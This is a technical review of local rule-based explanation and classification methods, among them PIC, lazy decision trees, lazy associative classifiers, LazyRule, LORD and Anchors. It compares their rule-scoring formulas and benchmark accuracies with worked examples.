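At α = 0.7, A is clearly higher for the rule that predicts "repay". But 75% of all borrowers repaid, so that rule's conditions provide no information. The applicant also belongs to a group in which nine out of ten borrowers defaulted. The rule that predicts "default" for this group has a lower A because the group contains only a fifth of the defaulters, and it ranks first only when α is above about 0.82.

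The first rule scores well because A counts all of its precision, including the part that comes from the class share. An uninformative condition has a precision of 0.75 for "repay" and 0.25 for "default", so at α = 0.7 it scores 0.35 higher for "repay". Recall can favor the smaller class when the classes are compared on a single condition, as with a1 in the seven-record table, where the smaller class scored higher. For common classes in large tables, the advantage in precision usually matters more.

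The m-estimate pulls a rule's precision towards the class share. This is useful for estimating how likely the prediction is to be right, because the class share is a sensible starting guess when few records meet the conditions. Weighted relative accuracy instead subtracts the class share from the precision, to measure what the conditions add. A rule used both to predict and to explain needs both adjustments, and A includes neither.

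### A precision floor instead of a blend

A different approach is to set a minimum precision and choose the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet it. Anchors work roughly like this, with precision measured on a model's outputs.

A precision floor is easier to interpret than A. With a floor of 0.9, at least 90% of the rows used to measure the rule have its class. At α = 0.7, A = 0.795 could mean a precision of 0.75 with a recall of 0.9, or a precision of 1 with a recall of 0.32. Anyone who shows a rule chosen by A should therefore also show its precision and recall separately.

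A floor on precision also prevents high recall from making up for poor precision. In the loan example, any floor between 0.75 and 0.9 removes the rule for "repay" and keeps the rule for "default". A rule that covers only one record has no exceptions, but it beats only rules that miss the floor. In the table of 1,000 records, the rule that covers 250 would win with a floor of 0.8.

A precision floor has its own problems. With a floor of 0.9, a rule with a precision of 0.89 that covers half the table loses to a rule that meets the floor but covers only one record. If no rule reaches the floor, the method needs a fallback or has to leave the case unexplained. Selection also favors the largest class again whenever that class's share is above the floor. If 95% of borrowers repay, a rule that predicts repayment from a condition every borrower meets has a precision of 0.95, so it passes a floor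 of 0.9 and has the widest possible coverage.

Many methods set a minimum precision, along with a minimum support to guard against rules that are precise only by chance. Fürnkranz and Flach found that these two minimums keep much the same rules as a single minimum on F1 would, except that they let through more rules that only just meet both. The choice between separate minimums and a combined score therefore matters most in practice when a method also has to choose the best of the rules that pass.

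### What comparisons of the formulas have found

The most systematic comparison is *On the Quest for Optimal Rule Learning Heuristics*, by Janssen and Fürnkranz. They put different formulas into the same greedy rule learner, which builds a set of rules for a whole dataset. They tuned the adjustable formulas on 27 datasets and then tested them on 30 others, with the following results.

| Formula | Average accuracy | Conditions in the whole rule set |
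|---|---|---|
| m-estimate, m = 22.5 | 78.7% | 46 |
| Weighted F, β = 0.5 | 78.1% | 52 |
| Laplace estimate | 76.9% | 117 |
| Precision | 76.2% | 128 |
| Weighted relative accuracy | 75.8% | 12 |

Precision and Laplace produced many narrow rules that overfitted the training data, while weighted relative accuracy produced a few that were too general. The tuned m-estimate beat precision on 24 of the 30 datasets and lost on the other six. Its best value of m was about 22, which corrects much more strongly than Laplace. With two equally common classes, a rule that covers five records without an exception scores 0.86 with Laplace and 0.59 with this m-estimate.

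Formulas that steered the search too strongly away from small groups also did poorly. Janssen and Fürnkranz connect this to an older finding that narrow rules cause much of a rule set's error, yet removing them lowers its accuracy.

They also tried to learn a formula from scratch, using 87,380 finished and unfinished rules. They fitted a linear formula to predict each rule's precision on one half of a dataset from its figures on the other half. The weights were 0.386 for precision, 0.165 for recall and 0.749 for the class share, with very small weights for the raw counts. When all the candidate rules predict the same class, the class share doesn't affect their ranking. The weights for precision and recall are in the same ratio as in A with α = 0.70, which is at the lower end of the range from 0.7 to 0.9 that worked best for PIC. The best version of F gives precision a weight of 0.8, which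 is also in that range.

This agreement is encouraging, but the exact figure shouldn't be taken too seriously. When Janssen and Fürnkranz instead predicted the precision of the final rule that each candidate grew into, recall got a higher weight than precision, and a large negative weight on covered records of other classes was the main penalty for exceptions. Adding rule length to the original formula lowered accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, which gives some support to PIC's decision to leave length out of the score.

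The best settings may not carry over to other algorithms either. When they put the tuned m-estimate into CN2, an older rule learner that uses Laplace by default, average accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points. They attribute the preference for precision to how their learner builds a rule set, since later rules can cover records that one rule misses but can't correct the ones it wrongly covers.

PIC needs a rule only for the case at hand, not for the records that rule misses, which removes one of the usual reasons for wanting high recall. The remaining reason is that rules with more support tend to be more reliable and more general. But recall is a poor measure of reliability, because ten records are the same amount of evidence whether the class has 20 members or 20,000. The m-estimate addresses reliability more directly. He and colleagues tested PIC only with A, so it is still unclear how much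 a different formula would improve its predictions.

Rules chosen for precision overfit even when they describe a model. In *Rule-based approximation of black-box classifiers for tabular data*, Maszczyk, Kozielski and Sikora trained rule sets to imitate four kinds of classifier on 29 datasets, so all the counts used the classifiers' outputs instead of true labels. They compared precision with the correlation between a rule's predictions and those outputs, and with C2, a formula that gives rules of intermediate specificity.

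For random forests, precision produced 82.5 rules on average, C2 produced 38.3 and correlation 21.1. Precision did best on the training data, where its rules agreed with the forest 97.6% of the time, averaged over classes. On new data its agreement fell to 87.7%, slightly below C2's 88.4%. For the other three classifiers, C2 also came first or tied for first. A trained classifier normally gives identical rows the same output, so the rules had no mislabelled records to fit, but they still fitted details of the training rows that did not hold for new ones.

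## Other learners that choose a rule per case, and how well such rules predict

Although He and colleagues describe PIC as the first method to build a separate rule-based classifier for each case, earlier methods from 1996, 2006 and 2012 also wait until they are given a case, then search the labelled records and predict from a single rule. Like PIC, they work from true labels, so precision and recall in this section are measured against those labels. Their accuracy figures are not the best available today, but the tests covered many datasets and give some idea of how well a rule chosen for one case can predict.

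### Growing only the path that the case follows

An ordinary decision tree has to serve every case, so the algorithm that grows it picks tests that separate the classes well on average over all the branches. But each case follows only one branch, and Friedman, Kohavi and Yun (1996), in *Lazy Decision Trees*, pointed out that a different test might suit that case better. Their algorithm, LazyDT, in effect grows a new tree for each case, but builds only the path that the case follows. At each step it picks a feature and keeps only the records that share the case's value. It stops when the remaining records all belong to one class or no longer differ in any feature, and predicts their most common class. Korfhage (2012), in *Lazy Rule Learning*, notes that such a path is easy to rewrite as a rule by joining its conditions with "and" and adding the class at the end.

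LazyDT picks features by information gain, the drop in entropy when the records are split. Applied to a single branch, this measure can miss an informative condition. Suppose 80 of 100 records belong to class A and 20 to class B, and the records that share the case's value are four from A and 16 from B. The condition reverses the odds, but the gain is zero because the classes are split 80% to 20% both before and after. LazyDT therefore first reweights the records so that both classes have equal weight. Class B then has 94% of the weight among the records that share the value, and the gain is 0.68 out of a possible 1.

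On the seven-record table, LazyDT first picks c2, which leaves records 3, 4, 6 and 7. Adding a1 next would leave two records, both in class 2, while adding b3 would leave one record, in class 1. Both groups are pure, and entropy, like precision, does not depend on how many records are left, so the two conditions tie for the highest possible gain. The prediction then depends on how the program breaks the tie.

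Single paths did badly in a more recent test on patient data. *A Novel Personalized Random Forest Algorithm for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Johnson, Cooper and Visweswaran, 2022) compared them with forests on six clinical and genomic datasets. The measure was the chance that a method gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

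| Method | Average score | Conditions per path |
|---|---|---|
| One path per patient | 0.583 | 4.2 |
| 25 paths per patient, averaged | 0.680 | 3.8 |
| 25 paths per patient, with random subsets of features | 0.733 | 4.2 |
| Ordinary random forest of 25 trees | 0.767 | 6.8 |

The averaged methods grow each path or tree on a random resample of the records. When they also used random subsets of features, the personalised paths came close to the ordinary forest, and the difference was statistically significant on only one of the six datasets. But this gives each patient 25 short rules instead of one, and the single rule, which would be easy to read, was not much better than guessing.

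The scoring probably explains part of this. Johnson and colleagues used plain entropy, without LazyDT's correction for unequal classes. In one of their datasets, 4.5% of heart failure patients died in hospital, which gives an entropy of 0.26. A condition that picks out a group with a 30% death rate would be very useful, but it raises the entropy to 0.88, so the search rejects it. Since every step must lower the entropy, a path can only lead to groups where fewer than 4.5% or more than 95.5% of patients died. On this dataset, single paths scored 0.515.

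### Mining the records that resemble the case

Because LazyDT adds one condition at a time, it can miss conditions that are only useful together. Association rule mining avoids this by listing every rule that is correct for at least a minimum number of records. Classifiers built this way normally list their rules before they see any case. In 2006, Veloso, Meira and Zaki, in *Lazy Associative Classification*, postponed the listing until the case arrives:

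1. Delete from every record the values that the case doesn't share, and drop any record with no values left.
2. List every rule that is correct for at least a minimum share of the remaining records.
3. Rank the rules by information gain or by precision, and predict with the top one.

One of their examples has ten days of weather, labelled by whether somebody played outside, and a minimum share of 40%. If rules are listed in advance, each has to be right on four of the ten days, and no such rule covers an overcast, hot and windy day. The lazy version applies the 40% to the five days that share a value with that day, so a rule has to be right on only two. "If overcast then play" and "if hot then play" both qualify, with no exceptions. "If windy then don't play" also qualifies, but its precision is only 2/3, so it ranks lower.

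Deleting the other values doesn't change any rule's precision, because every record a rule covers shares the rule's values with the case and so stays in the data. It only lowers the minimum number of records a rule must cover. A program that lists rules in advance could find the same rules by using a lower minimum, but it would also list a huge number of rules that don't cover the case.

Veloso and colleagues compared the methods on 26 public datasets with tenfold cross-validation, which tests a classifier on each tenth of the data after training it on the other nine tenths.

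| Method | Rules chosen | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| C4.5, an ordinary decision tree | in advance | 17.1% |
| LazyDT | for each case | 16.2% |
| Associative classifier | in advance | 15.5% |
| Lazy associative classifier | for each case | 14.0% |

LazyDT made fewer errors than C4.5 on 14 datasets and more on four. The lazy associative classifier made fewer errors than its eager version on 23 datasets and more on one. The lazy and eager versions differ only in when they choose the rules, so their comparison is fairly good evidence that choosing a rule for the case at hand helps, although a gain of 1.5 percentage points is not large.

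Veloso and colleagues also prove that the lazy version does no worse, assuming that a rule with higher information gain on the training records makes better predictions. The winner's curse is a reason to doubt this assumption, since a lower minimum also lets in more rules that look good by luck. This may have happened on ionosphere, the one dataset on which the lazy version did worse, and where they suspect overfitting.

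The lazy version was also slightly faster, taking an average of 6.9 seconds per dataset for the whole cross-validation, against 8.0 for the eager version. Different cases often need the same rules, so the program stores up to 10,000 rules with their counts to reuse. A store like this would suit PIC too, but He and colleagues don't describe one.

*Calibrated lazy associative classification* (Veloso, Meira and colleagues, 2010) describes a later version that averages the precision of all the qualifying rules for each class, instead of using only the top rule, and then rescales the averages to add up to 1. On the seven-record table, if a rule has to be right about only one record, eight rules for class 2 have an average precision of 0.68 and nine rules for class 1 have an average of 0.62. The case would go to class 2 with an estimated probability of 0.52. PIC also chooses class 2, but its rule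 "if c2 then class 2", with precision 3/4, doesn't show how evenly the evidence is divided. The 2010 method then adjusts these estimates to match how often similar predictions turn out to be right, and can decline to classify doubtful cases. Like the averaged paths, it doesn't give the reader a single rule as the explanation.

### LazyRule and its scoring formulas

Korfhage's LazyRule is the closest of the three to PIC. For each class, it starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds whichever of the case's conditions raises the score most, stopping when none raises it. It then predicts with the best of these rules.

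Unlike PIC, LazyRule completes a separate search for each class, so it would find the three-condition rule for default that PIC misses in the loan example. It is also much faster because it extends only the best rule so far instead of scoring every pair of conditions. On the 1,522 features of the breast cancer data, LazyRule would need about 3,000 scores per class to reach a two-condition rule, while PIC has more than a million candidates before pruning. However, LazyRule can miss pairs of conditions that are useful only together.

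Korfhage compared twelve scoring formulas. The table shows five of them, with results for 16,347 cases from a range of public datasets.

| Formula | Cases classified correctly | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace estimate | 77.5% | 2.8 |
| F-measure | 73.6% | 2.0 |
| m-estimate | 71.8% | 2.8 |
| Precision | 66.7% | 3.1 |
| Accuracy | 32.6% | 4.1 |

In pairwise comparisons on individual datasets, Laplace was significantly better 208 times and significantly worse 11 times. Janssen and Fürnkranz found the reverse order for whole rule sets, where a tuned m-estimate beat Laplace. Korfhage suggests that wide coverage matters less when a rule only has to classify one case.

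Precision probably did badly because LazyRule builds a new numeric interval for each case and class. To test whether a person 161.5 cm tall is an adolescent, it finds the nearest non-adolescents above and below that height and sets the limits just short of them, in the example at 146.05 and 169.4. Nearly everyone between those limits is therefore an adolescent. Intervals built this way for other classes are also nearly pure, as long as they contain any records, so precision hardly distinguishes the classes. Laplace does, because it favours intervals with more records. On a dataset of spoken vowels with 11 classes, predictions based on precision were right for 10% of the cases, about as often as guessing, and those based on Laplace for 29%.

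The accuracy formula did even worse, probably because it also counts records of other classes that a rule leaves uncovered as correct. A rule for a class with 1% of the records can therefore score 0.99 without covering anything. This doesn't matter when all the candidate rules predict the same class, but it does when rules are compared across classes, as LazyRule does. On thyroid data, the formula picked the right class for 0.05% of the cases. PIC's score is biased towards large classes instead, but the bias arises in the same way.

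Korfhage's experiments also bear on whether PIC would predict better with a more thorough search. When LazyRule kept the two best unfinished rules at each step instead of one, average accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.6%. Accuracy improved significantly on five of 31 datasets and fell significantly on none. Keeping three or four rules added another 0.2 to 0.3 points. None of these searches was exhaustive, but in this range, searching harder for one case's rule did not make predictions worse.

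Accuracy improved more, from 75.4% to 82.9%, when LazyRule used only the case's five nearest neighbours as training data. This put it level with a decision tree, the rule learner RIPPER and most nearest-neighbour methods; the only significant difference was with a method that counts the votes of 25 neighbours equally. But 54% of the rules now had no conditions, so for those cases the program predicted the most common class among the neighbours and gave no explanation specific to the case. Korfhage also tried a version that adds a condition even if it leaves the score unchanged. The average rule length rose from 0.9 conditions to 19.6 and accuracy stayed the same, so the predictions evidently depended on the neighbours and very little on the rules' conditions.

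These earlier methods make PIC's claim to be first hard to accept. LazyDT's path amounts to a rule, the 2006 associative classifier of Veloso and colleagues predicts with one rule mined for the case, and LazyRule was designed to produce one rule per case. He and colleagues discuss nearest neighbours and support vector machines as personalised methods, but none of these three. Korfhage made a similar claim in 2012, six years after Veloso and colleagues. PIC's contribution is a different way of searching for rules and scoring them.

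### Finding the rules in advance

A program can also choose a rule for each training record beforehand and store it. A new case then gets the best stored rule that covers it. This keeps some of the benefit of individual rules, and the slow step of choosing them happens only once.

HARMONY, a method from the mid-2000s, lists every rule with enough support and keeps the most precise one for each training record. Veloso and colleagues give its error on 15 of their datasets, where it averages 19.9%, against 12.6% for the lazy associative classifier. However, HARMONY's errors on two datasets, heart and glass, are so far above every other method's that they may come from different versions of the data. Without those two, the averages are 15.7% for HARMONY and 11.2% for the lazy associative classifier.

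LORD (Huynh et al., 2023) replaces HARMONY's exhaustive listing with a greedy search. For each training record, it starts with an empty rule for the record's class and adds the record's values as conditions, one at a time, as long as the m-estimate improves. It then tries removing conditions. Finally, LORD assigns each record the best rule in the whole collection that covers the record and predicts its class, and discards any rule not assigned to a record.

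A stored rule may be the best one for a training record but not for a new case. In the seven-record table, records 4 and 7 each have two equally good rules for class 2, "a1 and c2" and "b2 and c2". If LORD keeps "b2 and c2" for both, it has no class 2 rule that covers the case, which has b3. Record 3 also has two equally good rules, one of which is "if b3 and d1 then class 1". If LORD keeps that one, it assigns the case to class 1. A search for the case itself, using the same scoring method, would have found "if a1 and c2 then class 2", which scores 0.98, against 0.95 for the class 1 rule. This should happen less often in larger tables, because more records lie close to any given case.

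In tests on 22 public datasets, LORD had an average accuracy of 92.7%, against 91.5% for RIPPER, which learns a compact set of rules for all cases. Choosing the best m for each dataset raised LORD's average to 93.1%. The difference from RIPPER was not statistically significant. LORD was much faster, averaging 94 seconds against more than two hours for RIPPER.

The two methods differ most in how many rules they keep. LORD kept 9,391 on average and RIPPER 112. On Adult, LORD kept 8,213 rules, or about one for every five training records, and on a physics dataset with five million records it kept 1.6 million. Huynh and colleagues concede that nobody could make sense of the whole collection, but argue that each rule can still explain the cases it is best for. The rules are short enough for that, with 3.5 conditions on average.

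LORD uses m = 0.1 in the m-estimate by default, which corrects very little for small support. With two equally common classes, a rule that covers only one record and predicts it correctly scores 0.95. LORD does not predict poorly, even though such a rule can easily be a product of luck. This result and Korfhage's finding that Laplace beat the m-estimate suggest that narrow rules do less harm when a method chooses them record by record than in a compact rule set.

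### PIC on sixteen public datasets

He and colleagues tested PIC on 16 datasets, with five repeats of fivefold cross-validation. They compared it with three recent rule learners (DR-Net, BRS and DRS), the standard decision tree algorithm CART and a random forest. They conclude that PIC is about as accurate as the other interpretable methods. The averages over the 16 datasets give this some support.

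| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| PIC, α = 0.7 | 76.3% |
| PIC, α = 0.9 | 80.4% |
| DR-Net | 72.9% |
| BRS | 78.3% |
| DRS | 76.1% |
| CART | 80.6% |
| Random forest | 83.0% |

PIC gives each case one short rule, yet at α = 0.9 it matches CART on average and beats it on ten of the 16 datasets.

Some of the competing methods did worse than always predicting the most common class, though. DRS was right for 45.9% of the people in Adult, where about three in four have low earnings. DR-Net was right for 40.4% of the records in tic-tac-toe, where the larger class has 65%; He and colleagues think the dataset may be too small for it. CART scored 64.4% on the German credit data, where the largest class has 70%, which suggests the tree was overgrown. He and colleagues list no settings for CART, and a pruned tree might well have done better.

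PIC itself often does little better than predicting the largest class. Seven of its datasets also appear in the tests of LORD:

| Dataset | Largest class | PIC, α = 0.7 | PIC, α = 0.9 | CART | LORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 77.8% | 85.2% |
| Car | 70% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 97.4% | 90.0% |
| German credit | 70% | 70.3% | 74.1% | 64.4% | 75.0% |
| Mushroom | 52% | 95.8% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
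| Nursery | 33% | 83.9% | 92.5% | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 65% | 68.3% | 97.1% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Vote | 55% | 95.8% | 95.4% | 93.4% | 94.3% |

On Adult, car and German credit, PIC's accuracy at α = 0.7 is within a percentage point of the largest class's share. The same is true of two datasets outside the table, ILPD (liver patients) and transfusion (blood donors). Their largest classes have about 71% and 76% of the records, and PIC scored 71.1% and 75.9%. One would expect this from a score that favours common classes. The rules on these datasets are also not very specific to individual cases. On Adult, each test round had about 6,000 people and PIC used an average of five different rules, or one for every 1,200 people.

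LORD is more accurate than PIC on six of the seven datasets and less accurate on the other. The comparison is rough because LORD's tests used more of the data for training and a supervised method for splitting numeric features into intervals. The copies of the Adult dataset also differ, with 48,842 rows for LORD and 30,162 for PIC, and PIC's rules on Adult were limited to two conditions.

None of that matters much for the car dataset, so it is the most informative of the seven. It has only six features, all categorical, so there were no intervals to choose, and PIC's length limit was too high to have any effect. Yet PIC's rules averaged only 1.4 conditions at α = 0.9, while LORD's averaged 4.8. The information was in the table, since CART was right for 97% of the cars, but PIC's rules were too short to capture it, probably because of the same early stopping that makes PIC predict "repay"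 in the loan example.

He and colleagues also report that PIC beat every other interpretable method on six datasets, but they count a win if PIC came first with either value of α. With α = 0.7, PIC came first on three datasets (ILPD, liver and vote), and with α = 0.9 on four (COMPAS, German credit, transfusion and vote). He and colleagues picked the better α for each dataset after seeing the test results, whereas a user would have to choose it beforehand. The other methods had one setting each. Some of the margins are also tiny, such as 76.2% against 76.1% on transfusion. A fair test would choose α by a second round of cross-validation inside the training data.

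PIC's short rules are a stronger point in its favour. They average fewer than four conditions on every dataset, whereas DR-Net's rules often have more than ten, and 54 on one dataset. The limits on length explain some of this. At α = 0.9, the average was 2.00 on Adult with a limit of two and 2.91 on mushroom with a limit of three. But PIC's rules were also short on datasets where the limit did not affect them. BRS's rules are about as short, averaging three conditions or fewer, but BRS learns rules for only one of the two classes. It assigns a case to the other class when no rule covers it, which explains little about the prediction, whereas PIC gives a rule for every case it classifies.

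He and colleagues take a large number of different rules as a sign of personalisation. On heloc, a dataset of credit applicants, PIC used 127 rules per test round at α = 0.7 and 625, or one for every three or four applicants, at α = 0.9. Accuracy barely changed, from 69.2% to 69.0%, so the more specific rules made the explanations more individual without improving the predictions.

He and colleagues also looked for rules that only PIC finds. On the mushroom data at α = 0.9, PIC returned 23 different rules. For 19 of them, another method had a rule for the same class that contained all of PIC's conditions. The researchers call the other four "personalized", meaning that the three other methods didn't list them, though each was used for between 10 and 1,000 mushrooms. One of the four puts mushrooms with broad gills and a black spore print in the edible class. He and colleagues don't report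 whether PIC was more accurate than the other methods on the mushrooms that received these four rules, which would show whether the rules were worth finding.

### Thirty breast cancer patients

He and colleagues also tested PIC on breast cancer because it has many subtypes. The task was to predict whether a patient's cancer would spread, with 551 patients for training and 30 for testing. PIC had the highest accuracy, and they conclude that this demonstrates the rationale for personalised classifiers.

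| Method | Accuracy | Patients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PIC, both values of α | 63.3% | 19 of 30 |
| Random forest | 56.6% | 17 of 30 |
| BRS | 53.3% | 16 of 30 |
| CART | 50.0% | 15 of 30 |
| DR-Net and DRS | 36.6% | 11 of 30 |

PIC got two more patients right than the random forest did. With 30 patients, PIC's result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 46% to 78%, and tossing a coin would get 19 or more right about one time in ten. PIC took more than half an hour per patient, while the forest took one second for all 30.

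The bottom row of the table raises a more serious doubt. DR-Net and DRS found no rules on these data. A classifier without rules cannot distinguish between patients, so it presumably gave all 30 the same class. It was right for 11 of them, so the other 19 belonged to the other class. Predicting that other class for everyone, without using any gene data, would have been right for 19 patients, as many as PIC.

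PIC may still have got its 19 correct predictions by identifying some patients in each class, but He and colleagues give only the total, not the count for each class that would settle this. If PIC put every patient in the larger class, the 26 rules it used at α = 0.9 all predicted that class.

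## Anchors: rules tested on altered copies of a case

PIC and the lazy learners before it can use only the training records. A method that explains an existing model can also have the model classify made-up rows. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses this to find rules for single predictions. It fixes some of the case's features, replaces the others at random, and counts how often the model's output stays the same. If the output almost always stays the same, the fixed features form an anchor.

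One of their examples is a model of 400 boosted trees that predicts whether loans made through the website Lending Club will go bad. For one applicant, a credit score of at most 649 was enough by itself to anchor the output "bad loan". For another, the anchor for "good loan" combined a credit score between 649 and 699 with a loan of between $5,400 and $10,000.

### What counts as an anchor

Let f be the model, x the case and z a randomly altered copy of the case. A rule is an anchor if it covers x and

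precision = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z meets the rule's conditions) ≥ τ.

The user sets the threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. When several rules meet it, the best is the one with the highest coverage, defined here as the probability that an altered copy meets the rule's conditions. The rule always ends in the class that the model returned for the case, so classes do not compete with each other, unlike in PIC.

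In a small example, the seven records make up the whole distribution of altered copies, their labels are the model's outputs, and the model puts the case in class 2.

| Conditions | Records covered | With output class 2 | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 1 |
| a1 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 4/7 |
| b3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 2/7 |
| c2 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 4/7 |
| d1 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 4/7 |
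| c2 and d1 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 3/7 |
| a1 and c2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/7 |
| a1, c2 and d1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/7 |

At τ = 0.7, three of these rules pass, and the method selects "if c2 then class 2", which has a coverage of 4/7. At τ = 0.95, that rule fails, and the widest rule that passes is "if a1 and c2 then class 2", with a coverage of 2/7. At τ = 0.5, which is below class 2's overall share of 4/7, the rule with no conditions would pass, and the method would select it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their models on balanced versions of the data, which helps keep either output's share below the threshold.

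### Two ways to alter a row

Yu and colleagues give the full definition, which is to take the distribution of altered copies, drop those that don't meet the rule, and rescale the rest. The table above follows this definition. On tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues instead draw a whole row from a validation set and overwrite the features in the rule with values that meet it.

The two procedures can produce different results. For example, the invented model from the first section uses only f4 and outputs class 1 for d1 and class 2 for d2. The case has d1, so the model outputs class 1 for it.

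| Rule | Precision when keeping only records that meet it | Precision when overwriting all seven records |
|---|---|---|
| If c2, then class 1 | 3/4 | 4/7 |
| If d1, then class 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four records with c2 also have d1. If we keep only those four, c2 passes a threshold of 0.7 and ties with d1 on coverage, even though the model ignores f3. If we instead overwrite f3 with c2 in every record, the outputs don't change, so c2 does no better than the rule with no conditions.

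Overwriting therefore gives some protection against the problem in Rudin's example, where an explanation mentions race because race correlates with the features the model uses. In data on people released from prison, one of Ribeiro and colleagues' anchors for the prediction "re-arrested" was male, black, unmarried, one to five earlier offences and a crime not against property. They conclude that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions. With overwritten rows, a condition on race can raise the true precision only if the model responds to race. Sampling noise could still add a condition that has no effect, so it would be sensible to drop the condition, draw new copies and see whether the precision falls.

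However, overwriting can create impossible rows. Fixing an age of 19 and copying the rest from a 60-year-old might produce a teenager with 35 years of work experience. The training data would contain no such row, but the model's output for it counts towards precision like any other. The copied features are consistent with each other because they come from one person, but they may conflict with the fixed ones.

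The same choice arises for feature scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that replacing features and conditioning on them give the same result only when the features are independent. Neither method is simply correct, because replacing features follows the model more closely and conditioning follows the data. To interpret a precision of 0.95, the reader needs to know which rows produced it.

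### Searching with few calls to the model

Estimating the precision of every possible rule would take far too many calls to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues search as follows:

1. Start from the rule with no conditions.
2. Extend every rule kept so far by one condition, in all possible ways. Drop any extension that doesn't cover more than the best anchor found so far.
3. Sample altered copies to find the most precise extensions, and keep the best ten.
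4. If any of these passes the threshold and covers more than the best anchor so far, it becomes the new best anchor.
5. Go back to step 2 until there are no extensions left.

Keeping several candidates is called beam search. With only one candidate, the search could never undo a poor choice, and it would return the first rule that passed, even if it was narrow. Even ten candidates don't guarantee the widest anchor, because step 3 may drop a rule that would have led to it.

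Step 3 treats the choice among candidate rules as a multi-armed bandit problem, which is like finding the best slot machines, with unknown payout rates, in as few plays as possible. Each play makes an altered copy of the case that meets the rule and has the model classify it. The play scores 1 if the output matches the original case's and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the rule's precision.

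The procedure, KL-LUCB, puts a confidence interval around each candidate's precision. To find the single best candidate, it repeatedly samples the one with the highest estimated precision so far and, among the others, the one with the highest upper limit. It stops when the second candidate's upper limit is no more than a tolerance ε above the first's lower limit. With ε = 0.1 and an error probability δ = 0.05, the settings that Ribeiro and colleagues used, there is a 95% chance that the chosen candidate's precision is within 0.1 of the best. Candidates that are clearly worse get few samples. The version for ten candidates works similarly.

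Step 4 uses the same kind of interval. A rule passes when its lower limit is above τ and fails when its upper limit is below τ. Otherwise, the search draws more copies. An anchor thus involves two probabilities: the share of copies that keep the case's output, which must be at least τ, and the confidence that this share is reached, which must be at least 1 − δ.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between two distributions. Limits based on it are tight for proportions near 1, where an anchor's precision should be. If every copy so far has kept the case's output, a single check at 95% confidence needs 59 copies to put the lower limit at 0.95. Hoeffding's bound, a simpler formula, needs 600. The actual search needs more copies than a single check because it checks many rules many times.

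The search always finds an anchor, because a rule that fixes every feature makes every copy identical to the original case. But the anchor may be too narrow to be useful. For a man with a predicted 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor fixed nine of 12 features. A reader learns little from it except that the case is close to the model's decision boundary.

PIC stops as soon as an extra condition fails to raise the score, but the anchor search continues until a rule passes the threshold. In the earlier loan example, PIC stopped after one condition and predicted "repay". If a model's outputs matched the labels there, the anchor search at τ = 0.95 would continue to the full three-condition rule for "default".

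*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes an earlier version by the same researchers, which looks for the shortest rule that passes the threshold rather than the one that covers the most cases. They used length as a stand-in for the reader's effort, and built one rule greedily, in a way they compare to lazy decision trees, using Hoeffding's bound to decide between conditions. Short rules usually cover more cases, but not always. If "bankrupt last year" covers 1% of applicants and "low income and high debt" covers 20%, and both pass, the 2016 method returns the bankruptcy rule. The 2018 method returns the income and debt rule, which is more useful to somebody who wants to predict the model's output for other applicants.

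Altered copies take up most of the running time. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that an explanation took a few seconds to a few minutes, but Yu and colleagues say it can take several hours in some settings. When Yu and colleagues' method, MAnchors, explains a case from scratch, it also stores an unfinished version of the rule, with wide coverage and low precision. When a similar case arrives, it adapts the stored rule and continues the search from there. For the language model Llama 3 (8B), this cut the number of samples by 87% and made the search 8.74 times as fast.

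The adaptation step looks less suitable for tables. It replaces each value in the stored rule with the closest value in the new case, and for tabular data "closest" means the smallest numerical difference. As described, this step could turn a condition on an age of 40 into a condition on a 40-hour working week. MAnchors then removes conditions that contribute little, which should eliminate some of these mistakes.

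### How anchors differ from PIC

| | PIC | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Whose output the rule explains | Its own prediction | The output of an existing model |
| Rows used to test a rule | Training records with true labels | Altered copies with the model's outputs |
| Measure of breadth | Recall | Coverage |
| Role of precision | Part of a weighted score | A minimum that the rule must reach |

In a 2023 paper, He and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods may give worse explanations because they explain a model separately from building it. This is a fair concern, though it doesn't help an applicant whose bank has already chosen its model. They also write that post-hoc methods generally can't explain predictions with rules, although anchors had been doing so for years by then.

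When a rule covers two of PIC's records, its precision is calculated from just two labels, and more computing can't add another. An anchor search, by contrast, can make hundreds of altered copies that meet the same rule and get the model's output for each. This makes the winner's curse much less of a problem for statements about the model, but the copies add no information about real borrowers.

Coverage, unlike recall, also counts a rule's exceptions. For a given class, precision × coverage = recall × the class's share of all rows. Suppose one rule covers 100 rows with 30 exceptions and another covers 99 rows with none. At τ = 0.7 both pass, and the first is the better anchor because it covers one more row. The second has higher recall, because it covers 99 rows of the class and the first covers only 70. With τ at 0.95 the effect is small, because exceptions can make up at most 5% of the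 covered rows.

The two approaches happen to agree on the seven records. PIC returns "if c2 then class 2" at α = 0.5 and "if a1 and c2 then class 2" at α = 0.9, and the anchor definition gives the same rules at τ = 0.7 and τ = 0.95, respectively. But τ is a precision floor, which makes it easier to interpret than α. A small user study by Ribeiro and colleagues also suggests that people can use anchors to predict a model's outputs.

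### Capping the length instead

An anchor can have as many conditions as it needs to reach the threshold. In *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) instead allow at most k conditions and look for the rule with the fewest disagreements with the model. They tried values of k from one to seven, citing the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind.

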